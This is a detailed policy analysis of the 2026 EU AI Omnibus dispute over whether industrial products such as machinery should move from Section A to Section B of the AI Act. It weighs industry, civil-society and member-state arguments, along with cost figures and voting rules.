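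The other large associations had made their demands before Merz spoke. The joint letter of 12 March, published as DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), had 48 signatories. They included:

- DIGITALEUROPE itself;
- Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries;
- the Federation of German Industries (BDI);
- ZVEI;
- MedTech Europe, for makers of medical technology.

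VDMA did not sign. The signatories asked for the full transfer to Section B and for a separate law, passed quickly, to postpone the deadlines. Associations from Spain, Slovenia and Denmark also signed, although those countries' governments argued against the transfer.

The BDI had gone further in a February position paper (Khubbeeva and Pühl, 2026). It asked for the two sections to be merged and for a 24-month delay, twice as long as the German government had requested in 2025. It also wanted a guarantee that rules written under sector law could not exceed the AI Act's requirements. The Act would then cap AI rules in every sector, even where regulators saw a risk specific to one kind of machine.

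In July 2025, ZVEI wanted products already covered by EU product law removed from the AI Act's scope (ZVEI, 2025). By 30 April 2026, it was instead asking for Sections A and B to be merged, and it denied that it wanted deregulation, since the AI requirements would continue to apply through sector law (ZVEI, *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus*, 2026). Its president, Gunther Kegel, was less careful at the fair, where he said that additional laws for industrial AI were "superfluous for now", as Edinger reported.

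Bosch, the engineering group and car-parts supplier, is harder to count among the backers. Its chief executive, Stefan Hartung, complained in June 2025 that Europe was delaying its AI future "with excessive regulation", according to RTÉ's *Bosch CEO warns Europe against over-regulating AI*. But Bosch's press release for the fair, *Hannover Messe 2026* (2026), promoted industrial AI and made no demand about the Act. In its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Forderung einer vertrauensfördernden EU Regulierung von KI (AI-Act)* (2024), Bosch asks for regulation that builds trust and for requirements that match each system's risk. A company could hold that view and still want machinery to stay in Section A.

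The TÜV Association, which represents German testing and inspection companies, took the opposite side as the fair opened. It called for swift implementation of the Act in line with the Commission's proposal, so that industrial AI would have one legal framework across Europe, according to Kloepfel Consulting's *Implement AI Act swiftly* (2026). Its members had a commercial interest too, because they carry out the kind of outside checks the Act requires.

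### What "industrial AI" could mean

None of these statements defined industrial AI in legal terms. Merz's pledge could mean at least four things, each of which would have required a different change to the law.

- **AI in machinery.** This was VDMA's minimum. Machinery would move to Section B, and medical devices, radio equipment and the other sectors would stay where they were.
- **AI in every product under Section A.** BDI, DIGITALEUROPE and, by 2026, ZVEI asked for this. ZVEI singled out machines, radio equipment and medical devices as the most important cases. When the May deal freed only machinery, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomed it but complained that medical technology had been "left behind". Section A also covers toys and household gas appliances, so this reading cuts across the line Merz drew between industry and consumers.
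- **AI in regulated products, with no AI Act duties at all.** ZVEI's 2025 demand comes closest. Unlike a move to Section B, complete removal would also have freed the Commission from having to consider the Act's requirements in later sector rules.
- **All AI that companies use in production.** The fair's organiser, in Hannover Messe's *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026), listed quality control, predictive maintenance, process optimisation and data-driven services among the applications that would make factories more productive.

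The last reading is the widest, but it would have changed little for much of the software on the organiser's list. A program that predicts when a bearing will wear out would not normally be a safety component. Nor would a tool like the AI agent that Siemens launched at the fair, which writes code for automation systems and checks its own output. An exemption for all AI in factories would have mattered more for software that monitors workers, which is a use listed in Annex III.

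Edinger took Merz to mean a blanket exemption for industry. He warned that it would remove most of the protection from the Act's rules on training data, human oversight and risk management. He also thought the ban on manipulative AI should apply in factories as much as in homes.

Other evidence points to the narrower aim of moving products to Section B. Wildberger spoke of industries that were already regulated, which suggests products under sector law. On 23 April two associations of digital companies, BVDW and eco, asked him and Merz in a letter, *Jetzt handeln, um KI-Anwendung in Deutschland zu stärken!* (2026), to act on what they had said at the fair. The associations' most urgent request concerned labels for AI-generated content, but they also welcomed the merger of Sections A and B and said Merz and Wildberger supported it too. By that account, the government wanted to move everything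 in Section A, including medical devices and toys.

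## Whether the rules were too strict for industry: the companies' case and the rebuttal

Manufacturers complained more about having to apply the AI Act and their sector law together than about any single duty in the Act. DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), published ten days before Merz spoke in Hannover, has the most detailed version of their case. The association said it accepted all the high-risk requirements and wanted to change only the procedure for applying them. Opponents including European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights organisations, replied that this change would weaken or remove the requirements.

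### The companies' case

Under Article 43(3), the AI Act's requirements become part of the assessment under sector law. DIGITALEUROPE objected that the requirements are added in full. A machine builder must meet each one even if the Machinery Regulation already has a similar requirement, and nothing reconciles the two laws where they define a term differently, as they do with "safety component". Medical device law also gives "risk" a different meaning from the AI Act.

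In the same document, DIGITALEUROPE made the stronger claim that a robot maker must run two assessments that "cannot be merged into one". This is wrong, because Article 43(3) merges them, as a later answer in the document describes. DIGITALEUROPE could still reasonably complain that the single procedure contains two sets of requirements.

The missing standards made this worse. In its February paper, DIGITALEUROPE expected only a few AI standards by mid-2026 and several others no earlier than late 2026 or 2027. It said companies typically need at least a year after a standard is officially cited to build it into their products. It also doubted that the general AI standards would help much, because they would cover only part of the Act's requirements and might not suit every sector. Without suitable standards, a manufacturer that could normally certify its own product has to go to a notified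 body.

Those bodies were scarce too. According to DIGITALEUROPE, using a figure from the medical device bodies' own association, TEAM-NB, only about 20 of the 44 bodies for medical devices planned to apply for the separate designation under the AI Act. A manufacturer that found no body approved under both laws would either have to hire two or be unable to sell the product in the EU. DIGITALEUROPE gave no equivalent figure for machinery, so the best evidence of a shortage concerns medical devices, which the 2026 law left under the Act.

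Companies first faced uncertainty about how their systems would be classified. A Council of the EU text of the AI Omnibus calls the notion of a safety component "decisive" for classification, so a company that cannot tell whether its system contains one does not know whether it needs a notified body or a standard. In April 2026, the Commission's guidelines on this question were more than two months late. A machine builder trying to prepare early had neither the guidelines nor the standards, and this is the hardest part of the companies' case to rebut.

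The lack of standards supports a delay better than an exemption, and by April both Parliament and the Council had accepted a delay to August 2028 for products. DIGITALEUROPE replied that manufacturers would then face the same situation, only later. That is true of the overlap but less clear for the standards, since the delay was meant to allow time to finish them.

### EDRi's objections and industry's answers

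On 8 April 2026, EDRi and 31 other organisations sent the *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) to the Commission, Parliament's two lead negotiators and the Cypriot presidency. They asked for Section A to stay. In June, after the May deal, EDRi and eight partner organisations gave fuller reasons in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026).

Their central objection was that sector laws do not explicitly address AI-specific risks, so taking products out of Section A would open a loophole. TÜV AI.Lab, a testing-industry body that signed the letter, had found that 11 of the 12 sector laws in Section A contained no AI-specific requirements. DIGITALEUROPE replied that this described the law before the change, and that the Commission would add AI requirements to each sector's rules afterwards. Both statements can be true, because the gap would last until the Commission added them. The TIC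 Council, which represents testing and certification companies, expected the work to take five to ten years. DIGITALEUROPE called the extra time negligible, since the high-risk duties were being postponed anyway and the Commission could use delegated acts.

The twelfth law is presumably the Machinery Regulation, which has rules for self-evolving systems. If so, the objection is weaker for machines than for toys or lifts, but it still applies because the machinery rules set no standards for training data.

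EDRi also argued that the Act protects more than safety. AI built into a machine can set the pace of work, allocate tasks and monitor the people beside it, and machinery law is not designed to address bias or surveillance. DIGITALEUROPE maintained that the duties on data, transparency and human oversight would remain. But Section B only obliges the Commission to take those duties into account, so whether they remained depended on what the Commission later wrote. EDRi's argument is also limited, because Annex III still covers software that monitors workers, even when it runs on a machine.

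On simplification, the signatories pointed out that lawmakers would have to amend about twelve laws to put the AI requirements back, which could leave different rules in each sector. The trade union federation industriAll Europe made a similar point in a letter to Kokalari, Parliament's EPP co-negotiator.

The April letter does not dispute the shortage of standards or notified bodies. In June EDRi responded to the lack of standards and guidance by calling for more resources for authorities and timely guidance, without reopening the law. The two sides therefore largely agreed that the Act was not ready to apply but disagreed about the remedy.

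EDRi also argued that the delay gives companies a reason to launch early, because systems on the market before the deadline may avoid the high-risk duties unless someone substantially modifies them. DIGITALEUROPE saw the same provision as a necessary safeguard. By its reading of the Commission's proposal, once a manufacturer had sold one unit before the deadline, later units of the same type and model would be exempt too. A machine model launched in early 2028 could then stay on sale for years without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. This weakens the claim that manufacturers faced a cliff edge, at least for models they did not plan to change.

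DIGITALEUROPE also questioned the motives of some opponents. Three of the 32 organisations that signed the letter came from the testing industry, which earns money from the outside checks that Section A would require. They do have a financial interest, but the doctors, hospitals and consumer groups that also signed do not share it. The shortage of notified bodies also suggests that many testing organisations did not find the work very attractive.

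### What companies told researchers

The best independent account of companies' experience is *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), which dates from the month before the Commission proposed its changes. It draws on 15 interviews from September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 stakeholders. The interviews lasted 38 to 55 minutes, and one participant answered in writing. The team chose participants with a range of views, including banks, hospitals' suppliers, manufacturers and civil society groups. Two researchers then sorted the transcripts into themes derived from the answers. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* is the full study behind the white paper.

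Hacker and colleagues concluded that the AI Act itself was not the main obstacle. Companies struggled most when several EU laws applied to the same product, particularly where the Act overlapped with medical device law, the Machinery Regulation or financial rules. Most participants spoke well of the Act's aims and valued having one European framework. Several warned against reopening the law and asked for consistent, practical instructions instead.

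EDRi's side could cite the support for the Act in these results and the warnings against reopening it. Industry could cite the finding on overlap and the white paper's call for "a more sector-specific approach" to prevent double regulation. That recommendation is close to what DIGITALEUROPE wanted, although the researchers said they did not mean deregulation.

Some companies told the researchers that they limited or avoided high-risk AI, even when it cost them business. Others reported longer development times and customers who hesitated to adopt AI products. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, so companies were already reacting to rules they expected. Another participant, Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the company Empion, said firms that took the Act seriously were at a disadvantage because others ignored it while there were no authorities to enforce it.

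Several of the clearest examples of duplication came from outside manufacturing. The online bank N26 estimated an overlap of about 90 per cent between the Act's conformity assessment and part of Germany's risk rules for banks. A compliance manager at Tiplu, a health software company, thought human oversight was the only truly new element in the Act. The forklift manufacturer Jungheinrich, whose case is closer to the machinery dispute, supported the Act's bans on certain forms of surveillance and profiling. But it complained about having to produce "20 or 50 required documents" and keep them up to date, and would have preferred just to register its systems.

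Fifteen interviews can reveal what kinds of problem exist and how companies explain them, but not how common each problem is. The researchers also did not check these accounts against the companies' spending or product plans, so the reports of abandoned projects rest only on what the companies said.

### Figures on cost and scale

The figures that came up in the debate measured different things, and only one of them put a price on the transfer of machinery.

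| Figure | What it measures | Its limits as evidence for exempting machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €600,000 | DIGITALEUROPE's estimate of the duplicate first-year costs that a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer saves when machinery moves to Section B | A maximum, for one size of company, from an association that had campaigned for the move |
| €68 million to €204 million a year | The Commission's estimate of the savings from later start dates | Covers the delay, which manufacturers would get with or without the transfer |
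| Around €500 billion a year | An estimate of the cost of complying with regulation across the EU economy, cited in the joint industry letter published by DIGITALEUROPE (2026) | Not specific to AI, or to industry |
| Six categories | Machinery for which an outside check is compulsory | Does not count machines, or how many of them contain AI |

DIGITALEUROPE published the €600,000 estimate on 7 May 2026, the day after the final night of talks. It called these costs duplicative, meaning that manufacturers would otherwise pay twice for much the same work. But it also insisted that every high-risk duty would still apply through sector law. If so, a manufacturer would still pay once to check its training data or design human oversight, and would save only the cost of the second procedure. Whether that saving can reach €600,000 in a year depends on how much of the work overlaps, and the companies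 Hacker and colleagues interviewed reported very different amounts. The saving also depends on the machinery rules the Commission has yet to write.

Of these figures, the number of categories comes closest to measuring how many machines are affected. According to industriAll Europe, the 2023 Machinery Regulation reduced the categories that need third-party assessment from 25 to six, which suggests a narrow group. The Commission's draft guidelines suggest a wider one because they count the whole list of hazardous machinery. Neither interpretation shows what share of industrial AI would be high-risk, because a category could contain a handful of machines with AI or thousands.

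### Three factory systems

The overlap between the two laws matters only for AI systems classed as high-risk, and many common factory uses are not. Deloitte's *AI in manufacturing where innovation meets product safety and compliance* distinguishes AI that supports a human decision from AI that contributes directly to a safety function. Deloitte adds that the classification still depends on the sector law and its assessment procedure. Under the law as it stood in April 2026, the distinction makes clear whether the standard version of each system below is high-risk, though small changes in use can alter the answer.

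A predictive maintenance program reads vibration data from a conveyor belt's bearings and predicts when one will wear out. Its purpose is to avoid stoppages. If it is wrong, the belt stops unexpectedly and the factory loses production time, so the program is not a safety component and not high-risk.

Suppose the same program monitors the brake on a metal press that a worker loads by hand. If the factory replaces its regular brake inspections with the program's predictions, a missed fault could let the press close on the worker's hand. The program could then count as a safety component because its failure endangers someone, and certain hand-loaded presses are on the Machinery Regulation's list. If an independent monitor stopped the press when the brake weakened, the program would no longer count as a safety component, because a wrong prediction alone could no longer injure anyone.

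The program's developer may know nothing about the inspections or the monitor. Jungheinrich described a version of this problem to Hacker and colleagues. As a customer, it could not get all the information it needed from a provider that did not know how Jungheinrich would use the system. An exemption for machinery would free the developer from having to classify the program under the AI Act, but somebody would still have to work out whether the press was safe.

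In visual quality control, a camera with a trained model checks painted doors for scratches. The system is not high-risk because a missed scratch annoys a customer but doesn't endanger anyone.

Now suppose the camera checks brake discs for cracks, and a missed crack could cause a car accident. The camera stays in the factory, so it is hard to call it a safety component of the car. It is a component of the production line, but its failure does not endanger the people working there. The 2024 definition refers to people's health and safety without saying that they must be near the machine, so it is arguable whether the camera is covered. A manufacturer could reasonably ask for a clearer rule, and lawmakers could supply one without moving machinery out of Section A. According to EDRi, the final text excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control but keeps those whose failure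 would endanger health and safety. EDRi worried that providers would use such wording to present risky systems as mere optimisation.

The camera can also become high-risk if the factory uses its records to evaluate the workers who made the faulty parts, because the system then falls under the employment uses in Annex III. Moving machinery to Section B does not change this classification.

A light barrier that cuts a robot's power when something breaks the beam follows fixed rules, so it is not AI and the Act does not apply to it. If a camera with a trained model detects the person instead, the system is AI with an obvious safety function. Under the Commission's draft reading, it is high-risk whether or not the model keeps learning in use.

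The companies' complaint about double regulation is strongest in this last case, because the manufacturer would have to meet two sets of rules on risk assessment, records and protection against attack for a device that machinery law already treats as critical. But this is also where the AI Act adds most. If the training images contained few people crouching or carrying large boxes, the camera might fail to recognise them, and the Act's rules on data are aimed at that kind of fault. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives the example of a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure. Removing the duplicate paperwork would clearly benefit the manufacturer, but removing the data requirements as well would leave a known weakness of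 such systems less tightly regulated.

### Testing the investment threat

Busch blamed Europe's regulatory burden for sending most of Siemens's €1 billion for industrial AI to the United States. The AI Act does not explain well why a company would move development work, because it also covers systems developed abroad. Article 2, as reproduced in a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, applies to importers and distributors, as well as to foreign providers whose system's output is used in the EU. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* makes the same point about foreign companies that sell AI products in the EU. If Siemens develops robot software in Texas and sells it to a factory in Bavaria, it has the same duties as if its engineers had worked in Munich. Software developed in Munich but sold and used only in the United States would generally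 fall outside the Act.

The Act could, however, influence where a company automates production. A company that runs an AI system in a Texan plant and uses its output only there does not have to comply with the Act, but it would if the plant were in Bavaria. The Act could also indirectly affect where AI is developed, if European customers bought less of it and suppliers moved their engineers closer to more willing buyers. Some of the companies that Hacker and colleagues interviewed did report hesitant customers. But Siemens had set the money aside to expand its AI products.

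The timing also raises doubts about Busch's claim that he was "being held back". In April 2026 the Act's bans and its rules for general-purpose AI models already applied, but the high-risk duties did not, and those for products were more than a year away. No Siemens machine had yet needed an assessment under the high-risk duties. Machinery can take years to develop and certify, however, so expected duties may influence investment before they apply. In that case, the threat would have been based on a judgement about future rules that the EU was already rewriting.

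The Data Act fits his complaint better, because it has applied since September 2025. In its June position on the EU's digital reforms, Siemens (2026) asked lawmakers to repeal the mandatory transfer of product data to customers and others, and to exempt industrial software services from the rules that make it easier to switch cloud providers. Moving machinery to Section B of the AI Act would not achieve either change. Bloomberg's interview does not separate the effects of the two laws.

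Busch was still complaining after the amended Act took effect. In an interview reported by trend.at's *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026) at the end of August, he said that a law such as the AI Act or the Data Act took perhaps two years to pass, during which AI models might develop six or eight times over. The AI Act took even longer, at 39 months from proposal to publication by DIGITALEUROPE's count. Leaving the details to delegated acts, as Section B does, may let the EU update them faster, but it would not answer an objection to regulating AI before companies sell it. Siemens had published no regional figures that would let outsiders check whether the July change had brought any of the money back to Europe.

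## Germany's proposal and the ten governments that opposed it

To address double regulation, Germany asked the other governments in February 2026 to leave products in Section A but give sector law priority where it overlapped with the AI Act. By 30 April it wanted to move industrial products to Section B instead. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain rejected both ideas in a joint paper, and Politico reported that ten governments opposed the move to Section B. Those ten could not have blocked it in a vote by themselves, but would have needed only a few more governments to do so.

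### The priority clause of February

Germany's first proposal, in written comments that the Council of the EU circulated on 5 March, was to add a paragraph to Article 8 of the AI Act. Under this paragraph, if a law in Section A dealt with one of the Act's duties "in specific provisions with the same objective", a provider that complied with those provisions would automatically satisfy the Act. This is a lex specialis rule, which means that the more specific law prevails over the general one.

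For example, a robot might have a self-learning camera system that stops it when a person comes near. The AI Act requires the system to keep logs, and machinery law requires the robot to record data on its safety-related decisions. Under Germany's clause, the manufacturer could have followed the machinery rule alone. But Article 10 of the AI Act would still have applied to training data, because machinery law has no specific provision on it.

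Besides the technical requirements, the clause covered the duties of providers and users, and the Act's rules on monitoring after sale, incident reports and enforcement. Germany argued that the AI Act's rules were "often basic or very general", while sectors such as medical devices had more specific rules on AI or would soon have them. It did not want a company to run "two slightly differing quality management systems" for the same product.

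Three narrower amendments followed the same idea:

- A machine builder that followed Annex IX of the Machinery Regulation, an assessment procedure based on the maker's quality system, would automatically satisfy most of Article 17 on quality management. The Act's rules on risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting would still apply.
- Providers would not have to examine risks to fundamental rights if the system's purpose obviously did not affect those rights directly, or if sector law already addressed the risks.
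- Financial firms that complied with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on IT security in finance, would automatically satisfy most of Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

In one place, Germany did try to make industrial AI a category in the Act. Under the presidency's draft, providers of generative AI already on sale had until 2 February 2027 to mark its output as artificial. Germany wanted to extend the deadline to 2 August 2027 for systems intended "exclusively for industrial applications", a phrase it did not define.

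Although Germany sought lighter rules elsewhere, it wanted providers to keep registering Annex III systems that they had judged not to be high-risk. Otherwise, it argued, market surveillance authorities would have no clear picture of these systems. France and Sweden wanted to drop the requirement.

### The partial transfer of April

The February clause applied only to the laws listed in Section A, so it depended on products staying in that section. Germany added that it was still examining what the Act meant for industrial companies, after recent questions from industry.

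On 30 April Markus Richter, a state secretary in Wildberger's ministry, gave a different answer at an informal meeting of telecommunications ministers in Cyprus. According to Agence Europe, he recommended moving "industrial regulation" and leaving the rest in Section A. He called for a compromise between less bureaucracy and a clear legal framework.

| | Germany, February 2026 | Parliament, 26 March 2026 | Germany, 30 April 2026 |
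|---|---|---|---|
| Laws to move to Section B | None under the priority clause | All twelve in Section A | "Industrial regulation" |
| Laws to stay in Section A | All those the clause covered | None | The rest |
| Effect on the AI Act's high-risk duties | Apply directly, unless sector law has a specific provision with the same objective | Reach products only through sector law | Reach industrial products only through sector law |

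Richter's reported remark does not list the laws he had in mind. The machinery law was certainly one of them. The laws on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres would also fit the description, but the law on toys would not. The radio equipment law is harder to place because it covers both factory sensors and baby monitors.

Medical devices are the most important uncertainty. Germany had used them in February as its main example of a sector with more specific rules, but they are not industrial products in the ordinary sense. The Commission had proposed to move them in a separate law, so Germany could leave them out of the AI Omnibus and still pursue that change.

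A week before Richter spoke, two associations of digital companies had written that Merz and Wildberger supported merging the two sections completely. Either the associations had read too much into the speeches in Hannover, or the government narrowed its request after the talks on 28 April failed. Richter's version is closer to Merz's promise, which covered only industrial AI.

Much of industry still wanted the wider change. In a joint statement published by BSA, a software trade association, the signatories fully supported Parliament's amendment as a way to reduce overlaps with sector law. They too asked for a swift agreement.

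### Who the ten governments were

Politico reported on 21 April that ten member states opposed the transfer. Other accounts of its report name Austria, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain.

Part of Politico's list can be checked against other evidence. In early May, Agence Europe named seven countries among the opponents. Six of them are on Politico's list, and the seventh is Hungary. Three of the ten, Denmark, Slovenia and Spain, also signed a paper titled *Simplification Without Deregulation*.

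| Government | Population on 1 January 2025 (millions) | Share of EU population | Named by Agence Europe | Signed the three-country paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 49.1 | 10.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Romania | 19.0 | 4.2% | No | No |
| Netherlands | 18.0 | 4.0% | Yes | No |
| Portugal | 10.7 | 2.4% | No | No |
| Greece | 10.4 | 2.3% | No | No |
| Austria | 9.2 | 2.0% | Yes | No |
| Denmark | 6.0 | 1.3% | Yes | Yes |
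| Slovakia | 5.4 | 1.2% | Yes | No |
| Slovenia | 2.1 | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Latvia | 1.9 | 0.4% | No | No |
| All ten | 131.9 | 29.3% | | |

The population figures come from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and the totals use unrounded numbers.

The evidence for Greece, Latvia, Portugal and Romania is therefore weaker, although Agence Europe did not present its list as complete. Romania is the hardest to check because it was not among the 21 governments that sent written comments in February.

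No text signed by all ten has surfaced. The count of ten probably comes from adding up positions that governments gave separately. Agence Europe's *EU27 define their ‘red lines’ for negotiations with European Parliament* describes a working document in which several countries strongly opposed merging Sections A and B. A government could object in such a document without accepting every argument in the three-country paper. For example, it might reject the transfer but accept a priority clause.

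The three-country paper is undated. Its signatories asked the Council presidency to uphold the Council's mandate, so they must have written it after the Council agreed its position on 13 March. They did not name Germany, but they discussed DORA and the equivalence of Annex IX with Article 17, both of which appear in Germany's February comments.

### Which duties would have lapsed

Denmark, Slovenia and Spain called the transfer deregulation. They argued that several of the AI Act's duties were missing from Section B and would "simply cease to apply" to any product moved there. They listed quality management, the duties of importers and authorised representatives, registration in the EU database, transparency, incident reporting and surveillance after sale.

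They were right about the most important of these. The text that the AI Omnibus adds to civil aviation law shows how Section B works. When the Commission writes certain aviation rules, it must take into account "the requirements set out in Chapter III, Section 2" of the AI Act. That section contains the technical requirements, from risk management to cybersecurity. Quality management is in the next section, and incident reporting and monitoring after sale are in Chapter IX. The Commission could therefore carry over every requirement in Section 2 and still leave out those three duties.

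DIGITALEUROPE's assurance that every high-risk duty would survive the transfer would therefore be true only if each sector law already had an equivalent duty or lawmakers added one.

Other items on the list are weaker. The duty to register applies to Annex III uses, so AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a machine or medical device never had to be registered. Machinery law also has its own duties for importers and authorised representatives, the firms that act in the EU for a foreign manufacturer.

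The three governments also objected that the two sections reflected different kinds of supervision. Under Section A, the company remains legally responsible, while under Section B laws, such as those on civil aviation, a public authority typically has to authorise the product before sale.

VDMA answered that machine safety law was already strict and covered AI. A transfer would not have changed how machines reach the market, because machine builders would have kept the same notified bodies and procedures. But while a sector's AI rules are missing, it matters whether an authority examines the product. An aviation authority examines an aircraft's design anyway and can ask about the AI in it. No authority does that for most machines, so a gap in the written rules would leave more to the manufacturer.

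Their remaining objection was that the transfer would delay standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, were writing general AI standards for use in every sector. One of these standards, prEN 18286 on quality management, had already reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders comment on a draft. The three governments argued that if each sector had its own AI rules, each would need a separate standards project with its own mandate and timetable, which would multiply the delay that had justified the AI Omnibus.

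If DIGITALEUROPE was right to doubt the value of general standards, manufacturers needed sector standards anyway. The claim that work would have to start "from scratch" is also too strong, because a machinery expert group could reuse a finished general standard. But the Commission would still have to request the new standard and officially cite it, and the general AI standards had shown how long such work can take.

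### When two laws have "the same objective"

Germany's priority clause left more duties in place than a transfer would have, but the three governments opposed broad clauses of that kind too. They argued that a test based on objectives "conflates purpose with content". Two laws can both aim at safe products yet demand very different things. The governments expected that, without a clear standard for equivalence, authorities in different countries would reach different conclusions and companies would look for the least demanding route.

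This problem is more serious if one reads "objective" broadly. If it means product safety, machinery law shares that objective with almost every technical requirement in the AI Act, and the clause would remove nearly all of them. A narrower objective, such as good training data, has no matching provision in machinery law, so the Act's rule would stay. Germany's draft referred to "specific provisions", which suggests the narrow reading.

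Even then, some cases would be hard to decide. The AI Act requires that people who oversee a system can understand its limits and overrule it. Machinery law requires that someone can always correct a self-learning machine so that it stays safe. A manufacturer could argue that both rules are meant to keep people in control, but an authority could reply that the machinery rule lets operators intervene without ensuring that they know when the system is likely to be wrong.

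Germany's clause for finance shows how such a rule can go too far. Germany justified it by an overlap in cybersecurity requirements, but the draft also covered the requirements on accuracy and robustness, and a bank with secure computers can still use an inaccurate model to decide who gets a loan.

In an annex to their paper, the three governments tested the idea on quality management by comparing the Machinery Regulation with Article 17 of the AI Act, point by point. Germany's February draft would have kept the AI Act's rule on some of those points.

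| Part of quality management | Machinery Regulation, according to Denmark, Slovenia and Spain | AI Act | Effect of Germany's February draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Not specified | Procedures for the whole life of the data | Machinery procedure suffices |
| Development | Refers to manufacturing | Covers development of the AI system | Machinery procedure suffices |
| Accountability | Structure and responsibilities of management | Explicit accountability framework | Machinery procedure suffices |
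| Risk management | A general principle outside the quality system | Part of the quality system | AI Act still applies |
| Monitoring after sale | Register of complaints | Monitoring system linked to the quality system | AI Act still applies |
| Incidents | Immediate corrective action | Procedures for reporting serious incidents | AI Act still applies |

The comparison therefore wrongly attributes three gaps to Germany's draft. It also overstates the problem with development, because Annex IX, the machinery version of module H, requires a notified body to examine how the maker designs its products as well as how it manufactures them. The objection about data is valid but limited. Under Germany's draft, the manufacturer would no longer have needed to follow the Act's procedures for managing data, but Article 10 would still have required the data to be suitable.

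The three governments claimed that sector laws were written before AI became a regulatory category. That is misleading for machinery, because the 2023 machinery regulation has rules for self-learning safety functions.

Spain had supported Germany's idea in February, on the condition that a provider could rely on sector law only if that law contained the same requirement "at least at the same level of detail" as the AI Act. For cybersecurity, Spain added that the sector rules had to be aimed at AI systems and not just at traditional software. Spain was consistent with that position when it signed a paper against "same objectives" clauses.

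Spain's test would have been easier to apply because an authority could compare the two texts directly. It would also have changed little at first, since few sector laws described AI requirements in that much detail. Manufacturers would have gained relief gradually, as the EU added such requirements to sector law.

France took the opposite approach on cybersecurity. In the same round of comments, it asked that AI systems meet both the AI Act's requirements and the general ones in the Cyber Resilience Act where that law was relevant, because it considered the AI Act's measures insufficient on their own. An attacker can corrupt a model's training data or break into the computer on which it runs, and a defence against one does not stop the other, so two laws on cybersecurity do not always duplicate each other.

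### One law for AI or separate rules for each sector

The dispute over clauses stemmed from a disagreement about whether AI needs common rules at all in products that already have their own safety law.

One argument for sector rules is that acceptable errors differ between a packaging machine and an insulin pump, and the experts who know those products work under the sector laws. Germany made this point in its remark about basic and general rules. Another argument is that a manufacturer would have one rulebook to consult. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that a Siemens spokesperson told Politico the company wanted the reforms to deliver on the promise of "stopping double regulation".

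The argument for a common law is that AI can fail in the same way in different products. A model trained on unrepresentative images can miss a person whether it controls a forklift or a lift door. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had helped steer the original Act through Parliament, said that a complete shift would produce "twelve separate compliance logics", IAPP reported. He wanted Parliament to explore alternatives with the Council. The opponents therefore had support within Parliament, even though it had voted for the transfer.

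A company's preference can depend on its place in the supply chain. A software firm that sells person detection to makers of forklifts, lifts and cable cars can prepare one data file and one quality system for the AI requirements while all three products are in Section A. If they move to Section B, the Commission could eventually write three sets of AI rules that differ in detail. A company that builds only forklifts would prefer the move, because it would then deal with machinery law alone instead of both machinery law and the AI Act. The three governments had firms like the software supplier in mind when they called the common framework a "competitive asset" for businesses operating across sectors.

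Germany's partial transfer would have meant fewer separate regimes than Parliament's, but it would have required a line between industrial and other products. The software firm would have followed machinery rules for forklifts, and the AI Act for lifts if they did not count as industrial. A wirelessly connected machine can also count as radio equipment, so lawmakers would have needed to specify which law determined the status of its AI.

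The BDI had asked that sector rules never exceed the AI Act's requirements. This would have partly addressed fragmentation by preventing one sector from becoming much stricter than the rest, but a sector could still have become more lenient, which the opponents feared.

### What the three countries offered instead

Denmark, Slovenia and Spain said they supported simplification and proposed four ways to achieve it.

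The broadest was a set of targeted amendments to explain how sector procedures fit into the AI Act and how the Act fits into them. Lawmakers would remove identified duplications without presuming that two laws were equivalent.

Germany's clause would let sector law prevail wherever it had a provision with the same objective, and an authority that disagreed would have to show the difference. The three-country approach reverses that burden, since both laws would apply until industry demonstrated a specific duplication. This protects the AI Act's requirements better, but it could take years if lawmakers had to examine each overlap in each sector.

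They also wanted "full 'once-only' implementation", meaning a single application and assessment under both laws. They said the AI Omnibus already introduced this, but its procedure is for organisations that want to become notified bodies, not for manufacturers. It could help manufacturers indirectly by bringing in more bodies and shortening the queue for assessments.

The details were unsettled even for those bodies. The February draft allowed a single application only where sector law provided for one. Ireland noted that radio equipment law did not, and Germany proposed deleting the condition. Belgium doubted that one procedure could cover all the sector laws, because not every country had a central authority to run it.

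Under one of the two remaining proposals, CEN and CENELEC would write "bridge standards" that set out how and when the AI Act's requirements had to complement sector law, with combined testing. Under the other, the Commission, its AI Office and the sector authorities would publish joint guidelines with unified documentation. Bridge standards would answer machine builders' main question, which is what they still have to do once they comply with machinery law. But manufacturers would again have to wait for standards bodies and a Commission that were already behind schedule.

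None of the four proposals would have automatically excused a manufacturer from a duty in both laws. They addressed uncertainty and repeated paperwork, whereas Germany also wanted fewer requirements to apply. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said in Cyprus that his country favoured "simplification, but not deregulation" (Agence Europe).

### Whether ten governments could block the transfer

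Some reports treated the ten as a blocking minority. They were not, as the Council's voting rules show.

When the Council votes on a Commission proposal, a qualified majority has to pass two tests. At least 55 per cent of the governments must vote in favour, which means 15 of the 27. Those governments must also represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Opponents can therefore win in two ways:

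- Thirteen governments of any size withhold their support, which leaves only 14 in favour.
- At least four governments that together represent more than 35 per cent of the population withhold their support.

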